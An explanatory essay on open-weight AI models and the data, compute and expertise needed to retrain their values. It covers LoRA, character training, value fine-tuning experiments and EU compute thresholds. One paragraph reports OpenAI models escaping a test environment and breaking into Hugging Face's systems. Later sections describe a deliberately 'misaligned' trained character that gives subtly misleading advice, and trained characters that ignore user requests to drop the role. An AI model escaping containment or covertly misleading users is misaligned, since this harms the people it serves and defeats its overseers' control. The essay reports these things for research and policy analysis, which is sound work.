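# Open model weights and the resources needed to retrain an AI system's values

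## What it means to hand over a model's values

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls and sells access to the model. The leading American labs OpenAI and Anthropic sell mostly or only closed models. Most of the capable open-weight models now come from China, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8, and they trail the best American closed models by a shrinking margin, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026).

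Public debate about open weights is mainly about misuse, competition and national security, but open weights also matter for values. People ask language models about illness, religion, politics and their marriages, and the answers show stable priorities in what the model will refuse, which disputes it treats as settled, and how far it defers to the person asking. These priorities and judgements are the model's values, however one explains them. Value authority is the effective power to decide what those values are.

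Some argue that publishing the weights is the only way to give others lasting authority over a model's values, because under any other arrangement the developer can take it back. Opponents reply that the weights are of little use to people without data, computing power and trained staff, so the authority passes to rich firms and states. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how a model acquires its values and what resources are needed to change them.

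### From raw text to an assistant

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token by passing lists of numbers that represent the tokens so far through many layers of matrices. The entries of those matrices are the model's weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion of them.

In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns from trillions of words. After each batch of text, an optimisation program adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The program minimises the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token that actually came next. Nobody writes values into this formula, so the model absorbs them from the text. A model that has read a vast amount of American journalism and almost no Quechua will have absorbed many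 of the assumptions of American journalists and few of those of Quechua speakers.

A freshly pretrained model only continues text, whatever views the text expresses. In post-training, developers deliberately choose values for the model and turn it into an assistant with a character and rules of conduct. They use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of the answers they want, and preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Some developers start from a constitution, a written list of principles or traits, and have a model use it to write or grade the examples.

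Retraining a model's values could be cheap because a newcomer can redo just the post-training, with some thousands of examples, after the original developer has paid for pretraining. But sceptics can object that the model still retains whatever it learned from the trillions of words used in pretraining.

### Ways of changing a finished model

The simplest method leaves the weights unchanged. A developer puts a written instruction, called a prompt, before the user's words, telling the model to be formal, for example, or to answer from within a particular religious tradition. This takes little work beyond writing the instruction, and it also works on closed models, as far as the provider's rules allow. The instruction affects the model only while someone keeps supplying it.

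LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, alters the model's own computation using few resources. For a matrix W in the model, with d rows and k columns, LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns, where r is small. The model then computes with W + BA in place of W. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, W has about 16.8 million entries and the two added matrices have 131,072 in total, less than 1 per cent as many. They fit in a small file that its maker can share separately or remove again. A variant, QLoRA, also stores the frozen weights at lower precision to save memory. Both methods can reduce performance, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release*, a study of what people need in order to use the parts of an AI system that a developer has published.

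Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. For each weight, the machine has to store the current value and the data used to update it, such as the direction of the next step and running averages of earlier steps. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B therefore takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, four times what it takes to load the model at its original precision.

LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in which parameters training can change. With either one, a developer can choose what to teach the model and can use supervised fine-tuning or preference optimization. Two teams that both report having "fine-tuned" a model may therefore have done very different things, such as training on examples collected in an afternoon or on examples collected over a year.

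Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on large amounts of raw text, for instance to teach it a language it barely knows. Developers usually follow it with fresh post-training, because long exposure to raw text weakens the model's habits as an assistant. In training from scratch, the developer starts without an existing model and chooses all the text. This costs far more. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 review by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at around $100 million.

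### What comes with the download

A downloader receives large files of weights, usually with a licence and the settings needed to run them. The developer can withhold much else. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on general-purpose models, counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer releases no code, data or computing power and restricts the model's use. This is also the ordinary meaning of "open-weight".

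Downloading a model's weights gives the user a good deal of independence from its developer. The developer cannot recall the copies and does not see what people do with them. The user can run the model on local machines, and it will be the same model next year. Customers of a closed model have no such assurance, since Kapoor and colleagues observe that closed developers regularly retire models. Some closed developers offer hosted fine-tuning, in which a customer supplies examples and the provider trains the model on its own machines under its own terms. Kapoor and colleagues found these services more restrictive and more costly than work on open weights, and limited to what the provider has chosen to build. A religious school that has shaped a closed model this way may have to start again when the provider withdraws it.

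Developers usually keep the training data, which is a serious gap where values are concerned. Researchers need to compare the data with the model to learn how biases pass from one to the other and whether training amplifies them. Without the data, someone who dislikes a model's stance can measure it and train against it, but cannot look up where it came from. The developer also keeps the record of how users responded. Kapoor and colleagues list such records among the resources that closed developers have for improving their models and open developers generally lack.

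The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, set a stricter standard for AI in October 2024. As Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) describe it, a developer must provide code, parameters and information about the data, and leave others free to use, study, modify and share the system. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code and training data, or enough detail to rebuild the data. Most open-weight models are released with less than this.

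### Who decides what is acceptable

Kapoor and colleagues argue from these properties that open models spread the power to decide what model behaviour is acceptable. People increasingly get information through models, much as they do through social media platforms, so this decision is important and should take account of the people affected and the setting in which they use the model. The developer of a closed model decides alone and in effect imposes a single view on everyone. The developer of an open model also decides first, but downstream developers can modify the model to behave differently.

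On this account, open weights let more people set the limits of a model's behaviour. The argument doesn't rule out other ways of doing this, such as consulting the public. The stronger conclusion, that only open weights truly transfer this authority, depends on the fact that nobody can recall them, whereas a developer that consults the public can ignore the public next time.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the attack, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it turned to open models that it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A restriction presumably meant for attackers had stopped the victim from investigating. By this account, though, Hugging Face got round the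 refusal by switching to another model, without retraining. Some of the freedom that open weights bring is therefore a wider choice among values that other developers have set.

The case for open weights won its broadest industry backing in the same month. On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. Microsoft, which hosts the letter, now counts more than 270 signatories, and Anthropic is not among them.

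Nearly all the signatories are companies. A few are non-profit groups such as EleutherAI, and none is a university, local government or trade union. The text is commercial too. It promises "customers" greater control, meaning that organisations can keep their own data, adapt models to their needs, run them where they like and avoid dependence on one supplier. The word "value" appears only in its business sense. The closest thing to a complaint about values is in the press coverage, where AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) describes technology leaders as frustrated by the controls that OpenAI and Anthropic build into their models.

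Financial interests partly explain who takes which side. As Axios noted, Nvidia profits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue by selling access to models that only they hold. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, and the two sides largely agree about control. In a position published on 27 July, Anthropic sought no ban on open weights and agreed that they give customers greater control. It disputes the signatories' confidence about safety, particularly the idea that broad access to capable models must help defenders more than attackers, and it wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Others doubt whether open weights really transfer control to customers.

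### Access on paper

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, examined what openness does for each component of AI (models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power). They grant that the most open systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model. But they conclude that openness alone leaves the concentration of power in the industry intact, and that large companies often use the language of openness in ways that increase it. Although they write about industrial power in general, their argument applied to values would imply that a right to rewrite a model's conduct favours those who already own the data centres.

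The NTIA reached a more divided view. It found that the benefits of open weights may depend on whether data, computing power, skilled people and research funds are also available. It warned of a false impression of competition, in which there appear to be many players but a few companies still control most of the computing power and talent. The agency gave the example of Meta, which expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors by the end of 2024, at a cost of over $7 billion, when leading universities had hundreds. One industry group told the agency that it was unclear whether weights alone give users enough information to significantly change what they can do. But the agency also found that open models may serve communities too small to interest a large AI company.

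Those numbers are dated, and they are more relevant to building new models than to retraining existing ones. A university with a few hundred processors cannot compete with Meta at pretraining, but it may have more than enough computing power to change how a published model talks about immigration.

Solaiman and colleagues draw a distinction between availability and accessibility that this dispute needs. A component of an AI system is available once the developer has released it, but it is accessible to a particular person when that person has the infrastructure, technical skill and documentation to use it. They find that computing power is heavily skewed towards industry, but that fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than the original training, so more people can do it.

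Advocates of open weights concede much of this. Kapoor and colleagues mention expertise and the price of computing as barriers that may remain after release. Their summary, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Stanford CRFM, 2024), adds that open models are unlikely to make the markets for computing and specialised hardware less concentrated. The signatories of the July letter ask policymakers to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, which suggests that they don't think the weights are enough. The remaining dispute is over how much more a retrainer needs, and for which changes.

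### A power without the money

Governments have long passed powers down to bodies that may be unable to use them. Devolution is the transfer of decision-making power from a central body to a lower or smaller one. The usual argument for it is subsidiarity, the principle that a decision should be made at the lowest level able to make it well. The idea has roots in Catholic social teaching and is now a rule of European Union law. It is a reason to move decisions closer to the people they affect, but it can also justify moving a decision back up when the lower level cannot make it well.

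Ability depends partly on money. A village council that has legal authority over its school but cannot pay a teacher has only formal power. The Council of Europe's *European Charter of Local Self-Government* (2010 edition) reflects this difference. The Charter is a 1985 treaty that all 46 member states have ratified, according to the Council of Europe's *46 ratifications* page. Article 3 defines local self-government as "the right and the ability" of local authorities to manage a substantial share of public affairs. Article 9 entitles them to adequate resources of their own that match their responsibilities, and entitles the poorer ones to protection through financial equalisation. The Council's congress of local and regional authorities later put the principle more bluntly, as "who orders pays", in *Adequate financial resources for local authorities* (2014).

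When a government neglects that principle, Americans call the result an unfunded mandate, a law that requires a lower authority or a private party to do something without providing the money. By 1992, 172 federal mandates obliged states or local governments to pay for programmes to some extent, and in 1995 Congress passed an act to curb the practice.

Publishing weights without data, machines or staff resembles an unfunded mandate in that it transfers a power without the means to use it. The comparison is otherwise weak, because a mandate imposes a duty and nobody has to retrain a model. An unfunded mandate also leaves a county poorer, whereas a charity that downloads a model and finds it unmanageable has lost only a little time. Nor does a company that gives away a file have obligations to strangers like those a state has to its localities. "Unfunded power" would be a more accurate term.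 The harm arises if legislators or the public assume the power is effective and stop looking for other ways to share authority, which is another form of the NTIA's concern about false competition.

The Charter also helps distinguish between kinds of access to a model. Under Article 4, powers given to local authorities should normally be "full and exclusive", and no higher authority may undermine them except as the law provides. When a central authority delegates a task, the local authority should, as far as possible, have discretion to adapt it to local conditions. Downloading the weights gives a user something close to a full power, subject to the licence, while hosted fine-tuning is delegation, in which the provider decides how much discretion the user has.

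Devolution also requires accountability to voters, which downloading a model does not provide. Under Article 3 of the European Charter of Local Self-Government, freely elected councils or assemblies exercise the right of self-government. Someone who retrains a model need not answer to anyone. Even a well-funded retrainer may have no more right than the original developer to choose values for other people, and a transfer from one company to another would be devolution only in a weak sense.

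### A threshold that moves

The resource threshold is the least data, computing power and expertise someone needs to make a stated change to a model's values and show that the change holds. There is no single figure for it, partly because it varies with the size of the model, an effect that can be partly calculated.

A weight stored at 16-bit precision takes two bytes, so the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes. Solaiman and colleagues give a figure of 3.25 terabytes for full fine-tuning, or about eight bytes per weight. At the same rate, a model with 8 billion weights would need about 64 gigabytes, which fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100. The table compares the two sizes, using the price of about $25,000 per H100 that Solaiman and colleagues quoted in early 2025. The figures for the smaller model and the last two rows for the larger one were calculated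 by multiplication and division.

| | Model with 8 billion weights | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory to load at 8-bit precision | 8 GB | 405 GB |
| Memory to load at 16-bit precision | 16 GB | 810 GB |
| Memory for full fine-tuning | about 64 GB | 3,250 GB |
| H100 processors for full fine-tuning | 1 | at least 41 |
| Purchase price of those processors | $25,000 | about $1 million |

Few retrainers need to buy processors, because they can rent them from a cloud company for as long as the training lasts, and LoRA reduces the computing power they need. Running the retrained model takes hardware for longer, because users expect it to be available every day. Solaiman and colleagues put the minimum for running Llama 3.1 405B at eight H100s, or $200,000 before servers and electricity, while a model with 8 billion weights can run on a personal computer. Keeping a very large model in service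 may therefore cost more than changing its values. Open weights serve "anyone with access to the needed computing power" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*), and the size of that group depends heavily on the model. A small organisation can always choose a model small enough for its resources, but the assistant whose values it then controls will be less capable.

The threshold also depends on what a team wants to change. Tone is the easy case because warmth or bluntness shows in nearly every answer. Each training example therefore teaches it, and a team can check whether the training worked by reading answers for an hour.

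Stances on disputed questions are harder to change. Suppose a ministry wants a model to describe a border conflict as its own historians do. Someone has to write or check answers to many questions about the conflict, including oddly phrased ones and ones in other languages. Someone must then test whether the new stance holds when the subject comes up indirectly, as in a request for a short story or a travel plan, and whether the training has changed answers on unrelated subjects.

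General judgement, such as how a model weighs honesty against kindness or a daughter's wishes against her parents' in situations that no example covered, is even harder to test. No list of questions can include every such situation, so a team has to sample them and have people assess the answers. The assessors will disagree, and a model that does well on the sample may do badly elsewhere.

For a given model and training method, all of these changes require the same amount of memory. The labour of preparing examples grows, and the labour of testing grows even more, but an estimate based on processors includes neither. A price for "changing a model's values" therefore means little unless we know which values are being changed, in which model, and what evidence would show that the change succeeded.

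### Five questions for every case

Retraining efforts range from a few researchers with a small model to national programmes, and their makers report them very differently. We can compare them by asking the same five questions about each.

1. What changed, and how did anyone test it? A developer's description of the new model is weak evidence until someone has put questions to it that were absent from the training data. Tests by outsiders count for more than tests by the developer.

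2. What data, computing power, staff and money did it take? The usual unit of computing cost is the GPU-hour, one hour of work by one graphics processor. A published figure may cover only the final training run and leave out wages, failed attempts and data that someone else paid for.

3. Who chose the values? It may have been an engineer, a company's management, a ministry, or the people who would live with the result. The technical work can be identical in each case.

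4. On whom did the retrainer still depend? The base model came from somewhere, and the supply of new ones may shrink, a prospect raised in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from a Washington think tank. Processors come from a few makers. Civil-liberties groups told the NTIA that nothing requires the major cloud companies to host open models at all.

5. Who used the result? Authority over a model that nobody consults is authority over very little. Download counts give a first indication, though they cannot distinguish a school that relies on a model every day from a program that fetched the file and never ran it.

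## Open Character Training, a small team's retraining of small models

AI companies shape an assistant's manner and apparent values in a part of post-training called character training. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the traits they aim for, but not the full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025), including the code, training data and retrained models. Their four-person team had one member each from the University of Cambridge, the research training programme MATS, the Allen Institute for AI and Anthropic.

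The team retrained three small open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3 4B. The number before the "B" in each name is the approximate number of weights in billions. All three had already gone through their developers' post-training, so the team replaced an existing assistant's character and did not have to build an assistant from raw text.

### The constitutions

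For each new character, Maiya and colleagues wrote by hand a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for a humorous assistant includes the line "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The team revised the wording after testing early models. Anthropic's 2023 constitution instead consisted of instructions for comparing two answers and choosing the better one, and it dealt more with the content of an answer than with the personality behind it.

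The team wrote 11 constitutions and trained each of the three models on each one, producing 33 retrained models. Eight of the constitutions mostly describe a style or temperament: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three directly concern values. The "flourishing" assistant tells hard truths and puts humanity's flourishing first, the "loving" assistant deeply loves all living beings, and the "misaligned" assistant hides malice in advice that looks helpful.

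### Two rounds of training

The first round used direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The team generated the preferred answers with a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They gave it the constitution and instructed it to embody the traits. The rejected answers came from the student, the model being trained, which answered the same prompts without any such instruction.

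For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, training minimises

−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the student currently gives to an answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before training, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the team set to 0.1. The quantity falls when the preferred answer gains more probability than the rejected one, relative to where each started. The team added one term that penalizes large departures from the original model and another that directly rewards the preferred answers.

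Some of the prompts came from LIMA, an existing set of general questions. For the rest, the team wrote several questions for each statement in a constitution and had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, generate similar ones. With these tailored prompts, the student learned a character from far fewer examples. Before training, the team removed the constitution and the teacher's reasoning from the examples. The student therefore trained on ordinary questions paired with answers in character, and learned to answer that way without being prompted to.

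In the second round, the student produced its own training text. The team gave it ten reflective tasks, such as writing a Wikipedia-style biography of itself or a letter to an earlier version, and collected 1,000 responses to each. They also had the student hold 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Half of these began with an invitation to reflect on its character, and the rest had no set subject. The team then used the resulting 12,000 transcripts for supervised fine-tuning.

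This round was meant to fill in details that ten statements leave out. For example, the Llama model with the nonchalant character wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight principles of easy-going conduct. Maiya and colleagues found that the conversations were far more varied than the reflections and improved the quality of the final model's writing. They did not establish why the method works, and they suggest varying the amount and source of the text to find out.

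Both rounds used LoRA with a rank of 64, so the add-on for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is about 3 per cent of the matrix's size. The team merged the add-ons from the two rounds and published one merged add-on for each model and character.

### Did the character change?

Maiya and colleagues tested which traits a model displayed when given a choice, because models' descriptions of their own personalities match their conduct only weakly. They drew two words at random from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered a real user's question, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which of the two traits the answer displayed.

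The team used 25,000 such judgements, with each trait appearing in roughly 330, to give every trait an Elo score, a rating first devised for chess players. A trait's score rises when the model displays it over another, and rises more if the other trait had a high score. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means the model should display the higher-rated trait about ten times as often as the lower-rated one.

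Before training, the three models differed considerably. Qwen's answers tended to be methodical and formal, Llama's more colloquial, and Gemma's excited and even anxious. The average rank correlation between their trait scores was 0.44, where 1 means all three ranked the traits identically and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. Training on the "loving" constitution raised it to 0.87. The gaps between traits also widened, so the models had stronger preferences. Training on desired traits weakened opposite ones that the constitution did not mention. For instance, both the loving and flourishing characters became less arrogant.

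A prompt can also produce a character, so the team tested whether training had done more than teach the models to role-play. They asked the models 500 new questions, adding one of eight instructions to drop the character, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A small classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters each answer came from. Models given a character only by a prompt often went back to answering as the usual helpful assistant. Characters produced by activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal numbers as it runs, held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The trained characters were the easiest to recognise on average, and the second round of training made them even easier to recognise.

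This resistance is useful to whoever does the training. A counselling charity, for example, does not want a distressed caller to talk its assistant out of being patient. But one of the eight instructions only asked for a neutral tone, and a model that ignores such a request takes a choice away from the user. Deeper training can therefore give the trainer more authority over the model's values and leave the user with less.

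Another test began with an answer from the original model, in the old assistant's style. The retrained model then had to respond to the prompt "Tell me more" with that answer still in the conversation. Models trained in both rounds stayed in character more reliably than models trained in only the first. The table gives the classifier's F1 score for this test, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false and missed identifications. It also shows how often GLM 4.5 Air judged the trained model's answers more coherent than those from other methods, and the results of two of the five capability tests.

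| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-turn score, first round only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Second-turn score, both rounds | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| MMLU, original model | 67.4 | 74.1 | 60.6 |
| MMLU, flourishing | 64.1 | 74.2 | 59.5 |
| MMLU, loving | 65.3 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
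| MMLU, misaligned | 53.9 | 73.5 | 56.8 |
| TruthfulQA, original model | 45.9 | 54.7 | 43.9 |
| TruthfulQA, flourishing | 42.9 | 47.9 | 44.5 |
| TruthfulQA, loving | 45.4 | 47.4 | 46.6 |
| TruthfulQA, misaligned | 34.1 | 35.6 | 35.8 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions. Maiya and colleagues regard only the misaligned character's losses as notable. That is fair for MMLU, where the other changes are within the margin of error. But on TruthfulQA, Qwen lost about seven points with each of the two benevolent characters, several times the margin of error, even though one of them is supposed to tell hard truths. Checking only whether the model sounded candid would not have revealed this drop.

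### Manner and judgement

The team's example of a question about buying steroids suggests a limit to what the training changed. The original Llama refused in one sentence, and the caring, sarcastic, casual, protective and poetic versions also refused, each in its own voice. Maiya and colleagues describe the training as changing manner more than content, and most words on their list of traits describe ways of talking. None of the tests asked the models about abortion, a border dispute or a daughter who disobeys her parents, so a high score for gentleness would give a religious school little evidence that the training could change a model's answers to such questions.

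The misaligned character is better evidence that the method can affect a model's judgement. When a user wrote "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?", the retrained Llama suggested that people stay in marriages out of habit and offered to explore whether there was any justification for continuing. The capability tests, which are scored against fixed answer keys rather than by an AI judge, also support this. Qwen's misaligned version lost only 0.6 points on MMLU but 19 on TruthfulQA. The training seems to have changed which answers the model favoured much more than what it knew. This matches the constitution, which instructed the assistant to give plausible advice that might mislead.

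The result for Llama is less clear, because its misaligned version lost 13.5 points on MMLU too. That version's training examples included subtly wrong answers to general questions, so the scores alone don't show whether it learned to mislead people or lost knowledge. These tests also don't establish whether any of the characters would last through further training.

### Borrowed models and borrowed judgement

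Four researchers chose the values without input from any group of intended users, which is reasonable for a study of method. But they developed the flourishing constitution from the principle "do what's best for humanity", which came from earlier research at Anthropic.

The teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, is a larger source of other people's judgement. A constitution of ten statements does not settle what to say about Taiwan, corporal punishment or the duties of grown children. Whenever a training prompt touched on such a subject, GLM's answer became the preferred one and the student's answer the rejected one. The training formula does not separate differences due to the constitution from those due to Z.ai's training, so it rewards both. Maiya and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model picked up traits from another model's text even when the text had no visible connection to those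 traits. That effect appeared between models with the same pretraining, which GLM and the three students do not share, so any transfer here would more likely have come through the visible content of GLM's answers.

The rise in correlation from 0.44 to 0.87 is harder to interpret because all three students imitated GLM 4.5 Air, which also judged the results. The rise may mean that one constitution can give the same character to three quite different models, but some of the convergence may be towards the teacher. Repeating the experiment with a teacher and a judge from two other developers would help to separate these explanations. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and circularity from AI judges and recommend human raters.

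A team could avoid the problem by writing the preferred answers itself, but that would take many hours of skilled writing, whereas a teacher model can be downloaded. The project used base models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, a teacher model from Z.ai, and Hugging Face for distribution. It depended on what these companies had already released, but none of them had to approve the characters.

So far, the results are mainly useful to other researchers. But the published code reduces the expertise the next team needs, since much of the remaining work is writing a constitution and the questions to go with it. The team tested only models with fewer than 10 billion weights because it had limited computing power. Very large models cost more to retrain, as the company behind R1 1776 found.

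### The price of one value

A second experiment gives a figure for the computing needed to make a narrower change. In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to answer a questionnaire differently would also change how it behaves. They took 20 values from psychology research, including achievement, tradition and concern for justice, and assembled 594 short statements expressing them. A model rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly each statement motivated its actions. The researchers combined the statements with differently worded questions to produce 16,000 training examples.

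To weaken a value, the team set the ratings for its statements to a low number, kept all other ratings at the model's own level, and fine-tuned the model on the result with LoRA. The training contained no arguments or sample conversations, and the model only had to learn which digit to produce. As a control, the team trained another copy on the model's own unchanged ratings. They did this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B, the last from a research institute in Abu Dhabi.

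Retraining a model on one value took about three hours on one A100, an Nvidia processor with 80 gigabytes of memory that is a generation older than the H100. The team's total of about 60 GPU-hours covers all 20 values in one model, and doing the same for all three models would take about 180. Rental prices vary by provider, but at an assumed $2 an hour, one value costs $6, all 20 cost $120 and the three models together cost $360. These figures exclude the control models, the evaluation and the researchers' wages.

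The models' survey answers changed readily. On statements absent from the training data, the average rating of the targeted value fell by 2.0 points in Llama, 2.2 in Qwen and 1.9 in Falcon, while ratings of other values changed by about 0.2 or less. The effect on behaviour was much less even. To test behaviour, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. One writer had refused to lend money to a struggling friend because the loan might put the writer back in debt. A model that cares less about financial security should judge this refusal more harshly.

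The team measured how far the probabilities of the verdicts shifted in the expected direction. The average gain was 11.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Llama and 0.9 for Falcon. Even these figures overstate the shift because the measure adds the fall in one verdict's probability to the rise in another's, so moving five points of probability from "not at fault" to "at fault" counts as a gain of ten.

In some cases a model's survey answers and its behaviour moved in opposite directions. Falcon's ratings of personal security fell by 2.2 points, but its verdicts shifted 6.4 points the wrong way. Although the training was cheap, its success still depended on choosing the right statements to train on. The value of conformity in personal relationships transferred badly, and the team traced this to training statements about saying please and thank you, while the quarrels on Reddit were about boundaries,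 loyalty and old grievances. Dependability transferred better because its statements, which were about keeping promises, resembled the quarrels.

A revised version, *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, grouped the values into ten and found larger average gains of 18.3 points for Qwen, 10.5 for Llama and 5.0 for Falcon. When it also tried to strengthen values, verdicts moved in the intended direction by only 2.1, 3.6 and 0.6 points. This is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes to retrain a model cheaply, because a community adapting a model usually wants to strengthen its own values, not just weaken someone else's.

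The team also had the models play MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text-based games in which players can lie, steal or seize power to reach their goals. For this test, the team changed several values at once. A profile designed to reduce power-seeking cut it by about a fifth in Qwen and nearly halved the harm done to other characters. Falcon hardly changed. In Llama, a profile meant to reduce moral violations slightly increased them, from 88.5 to 91.7 on a scale where a player choosing at random scores 100. Behaviour therefore followed the survey answers in one of the three models, and no one could have told which one from the survey answers alone.

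### Counting the operations

Computing can also be measured in arithmetic operations, which allows a comparison between retraining a model and creating it. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is 6 × parameters × tokens. Processing each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

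Suppose that each of the 12,000 transcripts in Open Character Training had been 2,000 tokens long. The second round would then have used 24 million tokens, and for Llama 3.1 8B the rule gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Meta pretrained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the same rule took about 7 × 10²³ operations. The second round would have needed about two millionths of that.

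The assumed 2,000 tokens per transcript was too high. The transcripts averaged about 8 million tokens for each model and character, or fewer than 700 per transcript, which reduces the estimate to about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. The calculation also omits the preference round, which had about 6 million tokens. The two rounds together take about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one millionth of pretraining. The rule slightly overstates the computation needed for LoRA, which does not calculate updates for the frozen weights.

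An A100 processor can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. If it runs at 40 per cent of that speed in practice, it would finish both rounds in about an hour and a half, but would need roughly 180 years to pretrain the model.

This estimate also omits the computation used to generate the data. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on it takes, but the teacher also wrote reasoning that the team discarded, and the tests required tens of thousands more answers. Even if generating the data and running the tests took ten times as many operations as the training, the total would be only about a hundred-thousandth of the operations used in pretraining.

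The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, needs a larger machine than the student does. Its 106 billion weights take up 212 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so running it takes at least three processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while one is enough to train the student. A team without three such processors can pay a hosting company for the teacher's answers.

### One third of the original compute

European regulators use the same unit to decide when a modified model needs a new responsible party. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover anyone who modifies another company's model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the modifier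 becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The modifier then has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

For Llama 3.1 8B, one third of the original compute is about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. A team would have to repeat both rounds of Open Character Training some 350,000 times to reach it. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original figure can use fixed thresholds instead. These are one third of 10²³ operations for ordinary general-purpose models and one third of 10²⁵ for those that pose systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines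 for GPAI Models*. The lower threshold is still about 50,000 times the compute that the two rounds required.

Slaughter and May explain that the compute threshold is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It was never meant to detect a change of values. The Commission also wanted to spare most developers the paperwork. A charity or school that gives a small model a new character benefits because it avoids a provider's duties. But under those duties, it would have had to tell outsiders what it had changed and which data it had used.

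Compute would be a poor measure of value change even if the threshold were lower. Maiya and colleagues used the same procedure and similar amounts of text to make one Llama model that expresses love for all living beings and another that sabotages its users, so a count of operations does not show the direction of a change. It is also an unreliable guide to the size of a change. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, similar training runs changed Qwen's behaviour a lot and Falcon's hardly at all.

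The alternative is to compare the model's answers before and after the modification. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) considered this approach in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the abstract, they contrast it with indirect measures such as the amount of computing or data used in fine-tuning. The study is part of a series that, according to the European Commission (2025), informed the guidelines, though the guidelines use compute instead.

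An indirect measure takes little computing time. By contrast, Nie and colleagues needed three to seven hours on one processor for a single pass through the MACHIAVELLI games, and they made five passes for each profile because the results varied. Testing one profile in one model therefore took 15 to 35 hours, while training a value took about three hours on a slower processor.

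## Experiments on how deep and lasting cheap retraining is

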